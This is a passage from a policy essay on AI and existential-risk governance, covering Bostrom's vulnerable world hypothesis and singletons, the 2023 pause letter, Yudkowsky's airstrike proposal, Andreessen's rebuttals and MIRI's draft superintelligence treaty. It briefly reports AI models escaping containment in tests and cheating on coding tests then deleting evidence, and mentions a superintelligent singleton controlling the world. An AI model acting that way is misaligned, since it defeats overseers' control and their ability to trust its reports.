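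Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody else. A world government would give world order a "single point of failure". If a bad ideology or a special interest captured that government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative.

Bostrom had worked out much of this years earlier in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a journal published in 2006. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine or a moral code that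 everyone enforced on everyone else.

A singleton's chief advantage is that it can solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, or a race to colonise space that burned up the resources everyone wanted, which the economist Robin Hanson had modelled. Its main disadvantage is that a bad one would ruin everybody at once. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, rivals can overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and the rest can see that people elsewhere live better. A bad singleton would lack these protections, and might last for ever if it had good enough surveillance and mind control. Thiel makes much the same objection to world government, but Bostrom published his well before Thiel took up the theme.

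Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. An agency that controls taxation and territory has something close to the general jurisdiction that the world-state claim requires, so his writing on singletons comes closer to describing a full world state than the 2019 paper does. But he is making a forecast, about which he has mixed feelings, and he says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

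### Does he recommend it?

Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would give "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", with a strength "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. He considers it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says he has written almost nothing about the potential downsides of surveillance and global governance, partly because they are well known, and that nobody should infer that he thinks the arguments against them are weak. He offers "no judgment" on whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

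Philosophers call a reason of this kind *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of something but other reasons may outweigh it. Readers disagree about how seriously to take the qualification.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who research existential risk, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They cited Bostrom's paper as arguing "for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems", and warned that an authoritarian state could co-opt such systems. They saw little evidence that draconian policies against existential risk were necessary or effective. Some readers called this uncharitable because Bostrom had presented his view as a hypothesis, said he did not know whether it was true, and described the dangers of surveillance himself.

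Others replied that an author is responsible for how people are likely to read him. Bostrom had published the paper in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications" at the top, and had written a popular version for the magazine *Aeon*. In the box he says that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes those lines. These critics thought he should either have published the paper as pure philosophy, without the policy box, or have discussed the real history of totalitarian surveillance at length.

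In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who writes on global risks, sides with Bostrom on this point, although he disagrees with him on others. He holds that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

Bostrom asserts in his own voice that only strong policing and strong global governance would give general protection against a vulnerability the world may not have, and that this should make people more favourable to both than they would otherwise be. This goes beyond analysis, but it is not a recommendation, because he does not assert that people should end up in favour.

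Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder. He says anyone trying to protect civilization might find it prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, stricter rules about who can buy biotechnology supplies, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. But he also tells readers who can influence policing or global governance as a whole that fundamental changes in those domains "may be the only way" to get general protection. Cremer and Kemp gave too little weight to his qualifications, but they were right about the general direction of his argument.

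### Is the danger real, and would the cure work?

The most useful critics leave aside what Bostrom wanted and ask whether he is right. Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responds to an early version of the paper. Hanson calls himself "a big fan" of Bostrom and observes that Bostrom has made a habit of finding future problems that more governance could solve. Hanson complains that this search is one-sided. He argues that if Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future, somebody should look for unfamiliar harms there too, even though the familiar harms are well known.

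Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen anyone show a data series with that trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. He later added a remark by Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks in the published paper. Sandberg had found that an index of weapon lethality rose steeply through history up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

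These data cannot refute the hypothesis, since Bostrom agrees that nobody has drawn a black ball yet and is asking about inventions still in the urn. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a good reason not to rely on past experience. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". His expertise was a poor guide because the bomb worked on a different principle from the explosives he knew.

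Hanson's scepticism does more to weaken the case for the policy. By Bostrom's own account, the reason for more surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he gives no probability. To decide whether to build the Panopticon, one would have to compare the expected harm it would prevent from a black ball with the expected harm of its turning into a lasting tyranny. Bostrom estimates neither the probabilities nor the harms. Hanson recalls the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", and says it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less.

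Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that faster progress might be the better protection, because one invention can change how dangerous another is. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could make an engineered virus harmless. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should want to draw many balls at once. If the urn holds one black ball and its antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, there is an even chance that the black ball comes first. If they draw both together, they get the weapon and the defence at the same time. Speed also helps. If the weapon would arrive in ten years and the antidote in twenty, doubling the pace of research shortens the dangerous period from ten years to five.

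The argument depends on every black ball having an antidote, which Tabarrok thinks is almost certain but cannot prove. It also equates discovering an antidote with having it in use. A terrorist may need to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people before the virus does. Tabarrok can reply that an invention only counts as an antidote if it is cheap and powerful enough to stop the weapon in time. That definition makes the argument valid, but it also makes it much less certain that every black ball has an antidote.

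Tabarrok is more persuasive about the regulators. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, while North Korea and Iran might not, so the ban would chiefly stop the peaceful uses. A clumsy rule might also hold back the defence against a weapon along with the weapon itself. A world authority that made such a mistake would have no rival to correct it. For these reasons, among others, he thinks that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk.

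He overstates Bostrom's position in places, calling surveillance Bostrom's one-size-fits-all antidote when Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise "most vulnerabilities". In the discussion of the essay, Tabarrok said more accurately that Bostrom's recommendations "are about increasing global governance and surveillance on the margin", meaning that Bostrom gives people a reason to want somewhat more of both.

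The defenders' best answer to Tabarrok is that Bostrom's definition of easy mass destruction covers a technology only if it makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions. A virus that vaccines could stop in time would not qualify. Tabarrok's examples therefore suggest that black balls are rarer than people fear, but they do not show what to do about a real one. Tabarrok replies that even if a real one appeared, a state that could see everything might not use its power to stop a pandemic, and might do more harm than it prevented. Bostrom answers only the first of these objections, at best. He says that with effective global governance "the solution becomes trivial", but by calling it effective he assumes a government that is both able and willing to act.

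Surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, who would join the apocalyptic residual and give governments a reason to watch everyone more closely. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Red Guards beat a young astrophysicist's father to death and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel cannot show how often this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible, and Bostrom treats the number of destroyers as a fact about human nature that policing would not affect. Ćirković would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance, to find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He admits that a critic may think this far too complex.

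Nielsen accepts more of Bostrom's argument than the other critics do, but still dislikes his remedy. He calls it an extreme solution, to consider only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He would like to know whether anyone could design surveillance with very strong guarantees that it protected liberty, and he does not claim to have a design. He also says that taking the hypothesis seriously has made him doubt whether people should keep pursuing basic science openly and aggressively forever. This is the best evidence that the hypothesis can weaken a scientist's commitment to open inquiry, whether or not Bostrom intended it.

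### The three claims and the 2019 paper

The charge that Bostrom's paper is anti-science is false. He would slow or abandon a few lines of research that he thinks are dangerous, and speed up others.

The world-state claim is partly true. Bostrom gives a reason to want an authority that could overrule any country on matters of civilizational survival, but does not say that the reason is decisive. The authority would not need general jurisdiction. However, it might have to make every government watch every citizen all the time to guard against easily made weapons of mass destruction, and the limits on its mandate would then be little comfort to the people being watched. Thiel's fear is justified in that case, but not for the other types of vulnerability, where inspectors might watch missile bases or power stations and leave private life alone.

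Bostrom wants policing and governance as an alternative to halting technology, so the charge that their purpose is to halt it gets his argument backwards. He wants them to be strong enough to make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even if the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom is less clear about whether he would lift the controls once the danger had passed. He says a vulnerability can close when somebody invents a good enough defence, which suggests he would. But he also thinks some vulnerabilities may be permanent, and he wants a general ability to deal with inventions that nobody has foreseen. Since nobody can rule out another catastrophic invention, there would always be some reason to keep the system.

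## The 2023 call to shut down large training runs, and Andreessen's answer

Bostrom never said whether the world should adopt the controls he had described, but Yudkowsky advocated controls, though only on AI, in a March 2023 article for *Time*. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations in which the biggest AI models learn from data, and wanted states to be ready to enforce it by airstrike. That June Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had co-written the first popular web browser, published the first of two essays arguing that fear of AI is irrational and that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

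### Six months or indefinitely

Yudkowsky was responding to a milder proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and made public a week later. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules, and independent auditors would check that they were followed. The signatories said that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general" and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed the systems it already had.

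The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Musk, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause would affect only a few developers and leave existing products in use. The institute cited the precedent of recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted experiments because they feared accidents. At a conference at Asilomar in 1975 they prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest, and biotechnology then advanced rapidly. This is good evidence that people can halt a line of research without being hostile to science. It is weaker evidence that an AI pause would have worked, because the biotechnology industry barely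 existed in 1975 and few companies stood to lose money by waiting. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the AI letter the day it came out, and none of them paused.

Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. He also thought researchers could not learn from serious mistakes, because the first one would kill everybody.

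Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said states should shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use in a training run, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They should also track every GPU sold and immediately sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster anyway, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

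If Yudkowsky had complete freedom to write the law, he might make one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it learned nothing from internet text and never became able to talk or plan. But he would drop the exception at once if it was "remotely complicating the issue". This counts against the anti-science claim, since someone who wanted to stop research in general would have no reason to think of such an exception. It also helps critics who say that his ban would slow medicine, because he was willing to accept that to keep the rule simple.

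### The airstrike dispute

Many readers took the article as a call for violence. Vice claimed in its headline that Yudkowsky considered nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI, which is close to what he wrote. He had said that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one. He reasoned that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a superintelligence. Vice objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own policy might start.

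A post titled *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism of "calling for violence"* collects Yudkowsky's replies. He wrote that he meant conventional strikes by states, and that any use of nuclear weapons would be the other side's retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said he mentioned force because every law and effective treaty depends on it, and he thought an honest writer should admit what a policy would require so that opponents could argue that it was too much. He also believed both world wars began partly because countries were unclear about what would make them fight.

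Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening to strike a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. As a precedent he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which shows that one state can destroy another's dangerous facility without starting a wider war. But the UN Security Council condemned the attack, which makes it an awkward precedent for force he defends as *lawful*. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the threat to apply to nuclear powers too.

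Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He complains there that opponents falsely quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters". The phrase roughly summarises his policy, since an airstrike is a bombing, but the quotation is false. It also misleads people because it leaves out the treaty and the word "rogue", so a reader could easily think that he wanted people to sabotage data centres in their own countries.

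He argues that private violence would achieve nothing. If one executive left or one company closed, others would hire the researchers and buy the chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, but only delay everyone's death slightly. Only a rule that applied everywhere could work, and only states could enforce it. This argument may not reassure someone who wants to hear that violence would be wrong even if it worked, but he also gives a moral reason. People can avoid the law's force by learning what it forbids, but they can't predict what a vigilante will do.

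The proposal is more coercive than Baruch's in that Yudkowsky would use force even against countries that had never joined the agreement, whereas Baruch wanted to punish only members that broke it. But the coalition would have authority only over AI, so it would not be a world state. Yudkowsky also doesn't generally want to move decisions up to the international level. He writes that a product dangerous only to willing customers is normally a matter between them and the seller, and that cities or countries can choose their own rules for one that endangers bystanders. He wants international agreements for products that kill people on the other side of the planet.

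Critics reply that enforcing the ban would require a worldwide tyranny, as Thiel argued when he spoke of monitoring every keystroke. Yudkowsky answers that states slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without making ordinary people answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building the bomb. He thinks AI could be similar, because training the largest models takes billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, which inspectors could keep in a limited number of supervised data centres.

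This is a good answer as long as dangerous AI needs many chips. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which is why Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on computing power that falls over time. If the ceiling ever had to fall to the power of a home computer, enforcing the ban would require the surveillance that Thiel fears. Nobody knows whether algorithms will improve that much, or how soon.

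### Baptists, bootleggers and toasters

Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June on the website of a16z, the venture-capital firm he co-founded. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He considered developing and spreading AI a "moral obligation".

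Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* cites past panics about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and treats the fear of AI as the latest case. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised this as a belief that "Luddites come out of the woodwork" with every new technology. A record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, but it can't settle the matter, because some fears of new technology, such as the fear of the atomic bomb, were well founded.

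Andreessen calls the people behind the alarm "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms he takes from an economists' account of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it harmful, and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are people who truly fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that want regulation to protect them from start-ups. He argues that the bootleggers usually win because they know how to shape the rules. He cites the banking reforms after 2008, which in his view left the biggest banks bigger. He also says that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger.

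This is a good reason to read any licensing scheme carefully, since a large company can afford lawyers and audits that a small one cannot. Musk also gave people grounds for suspicion when he signed the pause letter in March and announced his own AI company in July. But the argument fits Yudkowsky badly. If governments stopped all large training runs indefinitely, no company would have a licence to sell what its rivals could not, and the largest developers would lose the most. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so people on both sides gain from their opinions, and a test based on income can't show who is right. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of Point Nine, another venture-capital firm, complained that Andreessen was psychoanalysing his opponents instead of answering them.

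Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", as quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI has no such history and is code that people own and control. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that AI has no goals and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does, "because it's not alive".

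Andreessen's weak step is to infer that AI has no goals because it is not alive. A chess program is not alive and has no feelings about its opponent, but it reliably finds the moves that win. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to have goals only in that sense. By 2026, Yudkowsky could point to models that broke out of containment during tests, and to models that cheated on coding tests and then removed the evidence. Such behaviour does not show that AI will kill everyone, but it does weaken Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

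Andreessen also objected that the people he calls Baptists offer no testable hypothesis and do not say what would prove them wrong. He called their position "non-scientific" and said that he would not normally question their motives, but would do so because they were already calling for physical violence. The demand for a test is reasonable. Nobody can safely run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether more capable models deceive their testers more often.

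Andreessen's last argument is that the greatest danger is China winning "global AI dominance" and spreading its use of AI for controlling people. That is a serious objection to a pause by American companies alone. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for rivals to catch up, but that answer doesn't apply to a longer pause. Yudkowsky wanted China inside the agreement because he thought a superintelligence would kill people there too. The objection to his plan is therefore that China might not sign or might not comply.

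### The list of enemies and the accelerationists

On 16 October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) broadened the case from AI to technology as a whole. He claimed that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates, and that progress has continued "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the essay and called it an "apostolic credo".

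Andreessen describes his enemies as bad ideas, not bad people. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for six decades under various names, starting his list with "existential risk" and continuing with sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", "risk management" and several others. Later he adds central planning and the "Universal and Homogeneous State" that the philosopher Alexandre Kojève expected at the end of history. His enemies therefore include both hostility to technology and a world state, as in Thiel's charge. But Andreessen does not claim that people who worry about existential risk want a world state. He quotes none of them, and he gives a list of "patron saints" to read instead of notes and citations.

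Andreessen's best evidence is nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, and thinks this may have been the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Everybody sees the damage when a reactor fails, but nobody can name the people who fell ill because a coal plant stayed open, so regulators can easily overlook that harm. However, nuclear accidents are limited, and engineers can improve reactors after each one. Yudkowsky denies that either would be true of superintelligence.

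The first patron saint on the list is "@BasedBeffJezos", the online name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In 2022 he helped start a movement on Twitter called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement whose donors pay for much of the research on AI safety. Accelerationists want people to speed up technological development, above all in AI. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

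"Decel" describes Yudkowsky's position on AI more accurately than "luddite" does, because he openly wants to slow AI development and then stop it. But the word is misleading when people extend it beyond AI. Andreessen groups "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" together and defines them as a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Someone who wants to halt large training runs to keep everybody alive wants none of those things.

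Verdon went much further than calling Yudkowsky a decel. Clarke reports in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Theory Is Misguided* that Verdon reposted a video of Thiel and called Yudkowsky "basically the Anti-Christ". Clarke dislikes the Christian language but agrees with the general point. He reasons that if AI could solve the world's greatest problems and extend human life, a man who wants to stop it "represents the greatest evil". This follows only if AI will do those things without killing people first, which is the point in dispute.

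Yudkowsky has in turn accused some accelerationists of taunting safety advocates to commit violence, because an attack would discredit the safety advocates' cause. He adds that other accelerationists objected to the taunts, and that he sees "bad apples and not a bad barrel".

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took a position between the two camps in *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does harm, but he denied that people should speed up every technology equally. He favoured technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin distrusts central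 authorities and hopes that better defences will make them less necessary.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies favour defence. Yudkowsky says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find critical flaws in every operating system and browser, an ability that helps both programmers who repair software and criminals who break into it. Even so, Buterin's position shows that someone can share most of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and still reject his conclusion about AI.

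### What delay would cost

Andreessen's most serious accusation is that slowing AI kills people. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and he calls deaths that happen because AI was delayed "a form of murder".

Suppose that AI would save *L* lives a year, and that a halt delays this by *D* years. The delay then costs *D* × *L* lives. Suppose also that the halt lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills all *N* people on Earth by an amount *p*. On average it saves *p* × *N* lives. The two sides are equal when *p* = *D* × *L* / *N*, and the halt is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by more than that. With *N* at eight billion, the break-even values are:

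| Lives AI would save each year | Six-month pause | Thirty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (slightly fewer than die on the roads) | 0.006% | 0.4% |
| 20 million (about a third of all deaths) | 0.125% | 7.5% |
| 60 million (about all deaths) | 0.375% | 22.5% |

A six-month pause would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction only slightly. If AI would save a million lives a year, the delay would lose 500,000 lives, and lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 16,000 would save as many on average. The pause might not achieve even that, because Yudkowsky thought six months far too short to solve the problem, and a pause during which nobody improved safety would only postpone AI's benefits.

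The thirty-year halt is harder to judge. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks thirty years of safety research would halve it, would expect the halt to save 400 million lives on average. If AI would have saved a million people a year, the halt would lose 30 million lives and is clearly worth it. If AI would have saved 20 million a year, the halt would lose 600 million and do more harm than good. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the halt, because they disagree about how many lives AI would save through medicine.

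The number of lives at stake also depends on what the halt covers. AI that designs drugs might provide much of the benefit without ever being able to plan, so the biology exception that Yudkowsky was ready to drop could save a great many people. Enforcement also puts lives at risk. If the threat of airstrikes added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people, the expected death toll would rise by another 20 million.

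Counting people who are not yet born favours a halt, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a halt would only delay the benefits for them. Andreessen hopes that the population will grow to 50 billion or more. If extinction would kill 50 billion people instead of eight billion, the break-even value for a thirty-year halt, with 20 million lives lost each year, falls from 7.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

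Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain without a halt, so by his estimate a halt with a one-in-four chance of preventing it would be justified even if it led to as many deaths as occur worldwide in thirty years. Andreessen assumes that AI will not kill humanity, so a halt can't lower the risk and every year of delay only does harm. But if delaying a cure is a form of murder, so is raising the risk of extinction, and each added percentage point means 80 million more deaths on average. To avoid that conclusion, he has to show that the risk is negligible, and his main argument for this is that AI has no goals because it is not alive.

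## The 2025 proposals to ban superintelligence by treaty

Yudkowsky outlined his worldwide halt in a few paragraphs of a 2023 magazine article, which left most practical questions open. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later the technical governance team at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft agreement between states. Its fifteen articles cover who would govern, who would pay and how a country could leave, so readers can check the text for themselves to see whether it would create a world government.

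### From the book to the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, and their book's website includes a sample treaty. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of the House of Representatives and the Senate had asked what legislation would help, and the treaty was one answer. MIRI presents it as an illustration and admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

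Others had proposed such a treaty before 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a draft for a worldwide moratorium and criticized the scarcity of concrete proposals.

The treaty on the book's website relied on a highly centralised international authority that would check compliance itself. Within a few months MIRI had moved away from a strong central authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the revised draft, published in November. Under it, an international body coordinates, while the member states, above all the United States and China, do most of the checking with their own intelligence agencies.

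Scher and his colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon, because the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same limits and describes a gradual route to them. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking AI chips at home. Later they would notify each other of large training runs and test ways of checking on each other. They would agree on binding limits and invite other countries to join only after these steps.

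### Limits on training and chips

The draft would have states ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

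Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They set the limit low because better algorithms keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation.

To get permission, a developer's government would report the code, data and expected computation to a new Coalition Technical Body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The body could make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

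The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip with three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. They would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A university in Brazil would therefore need permission from the US and Chinese governments to train a model on them for ten days.

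Governments would have 120 days to register every larger group of chips and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. If nobody could tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

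The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which looks feasible because the industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

These rules would heavily burden AI companies and inconvenience many universities. They would barely affect anyone else, because very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

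### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and, according to MIRI, perhaps its only ones. The Council could act only by consensus. It would appoint the technical body's Director-General, approve surprise inspections and set the budget, which its members would fund. In an emergency the Director-General alone could lower the training limits or widen the research ban, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

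Because of the consensus rule, neither superpower would answer to a higher authority. If China suspected a secret American project and asked for a surprise inspection, the United States could block it. China would have to rely on its own intelligence services, the inspectors at declared data centres, and whistleblowers, whom every member would have to protect. This is a weakness in an arms-control agreement, but it is strong evidence against the world-state claim, since a world government would not need its members' consent to inspect them.

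Other countries would have no vote on the Council unless its members admitted them, although the Council could invite them to its debates. American and Chinese officials could interview these countries' scientists and place auditors in some of their research organisations. This arrangement would be closer to joint rule over AI by two countries than to world government.

A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would need the technical body's authorisation to sell that country other chips made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern phones and laptops.

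The draft would also let any member sabotage or bomb a state's or group's project, even in a country that had not signed, if there were credible evidence that it aimed to build a superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attack would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone, and could not be a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and say that it "may require pre-emptive actions".

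One government could therefore start a war based on its own reading of the evidence. The Council would review whether the attack had been necessary, but an attacker that sat on the Council could veto an unfavourable finding.

Leaving the treaty would give a country little protection. It would have to give twelve months' notice, and during that year the other members could make sure it kept no means of building a superintelligence. After that, it would face the same embargo and threat of force as a country that had never joined.

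| | Scope | Coercion | Exit | Taxing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear weapons and the material for them | Inspectors visit declared sites, and the agency can report violators to the Security Council | Three months' notice | None; the agency's members pay dues |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Members can demand surprise inspections, recommend sanctions and take a case to the UN | Ninety days' notice | None; members pay dues |
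| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, AI chips, and some research on both | Inspectors can refuse or pause a training run, and members may sanction, sabotage or bomb projects in any country | Twelve months' notice, while the others remove the means of building a superintelligence | None; Council members pay |
| World state | Everything | Its own courts and police act everywhere | None | Full |

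The draft resembles existing treaties in scope and finances, but it treats countries that don't join far more harshly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and his colleagues think the world can survive a few countries getting nuclear weapons this way, but not even one building superintelligence. Unlike Baruch's 1946 plan, theirs leaves the dangerous facilities in private hands and gives two great powers the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

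This agreement would not create a world government. The Council could make rules only about AI and the chips it runs on. It would have no army, police or power to tax, and member states would supply any force. A country facing an airstrike may still object, but it could make the same objection to any powerful state that attacks a weaker one.

### The ban on research

The draft's article on research gives critics better evidence for the anti-science claim than anything in Bostrom's paper or Yudkowsky's 2023 article, because governments would forbid people to find certain things out. They would restrict four kinds of work:

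- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered chips that inspectors cannot watch;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips;
- better ways to manufacture those chips or their parts.

The technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish anyone who carried it out. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore whether a researcher who deliberately tries to build a superintelligence at humanity's expense commits a crime against humanity.

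Verification would mean tracking people as well as machines. Officials could interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and monitor where they were employed. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ about a million people, but perhaps only a few thousand are core researchers.

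The draft permits and encourages AI research for particular applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling. Chemists and biologists could continue most of their work as before, using any AI model that existed when the agreement took effect. The ban would cover the central part of one branch of computer science and a good deal of chip engineering.

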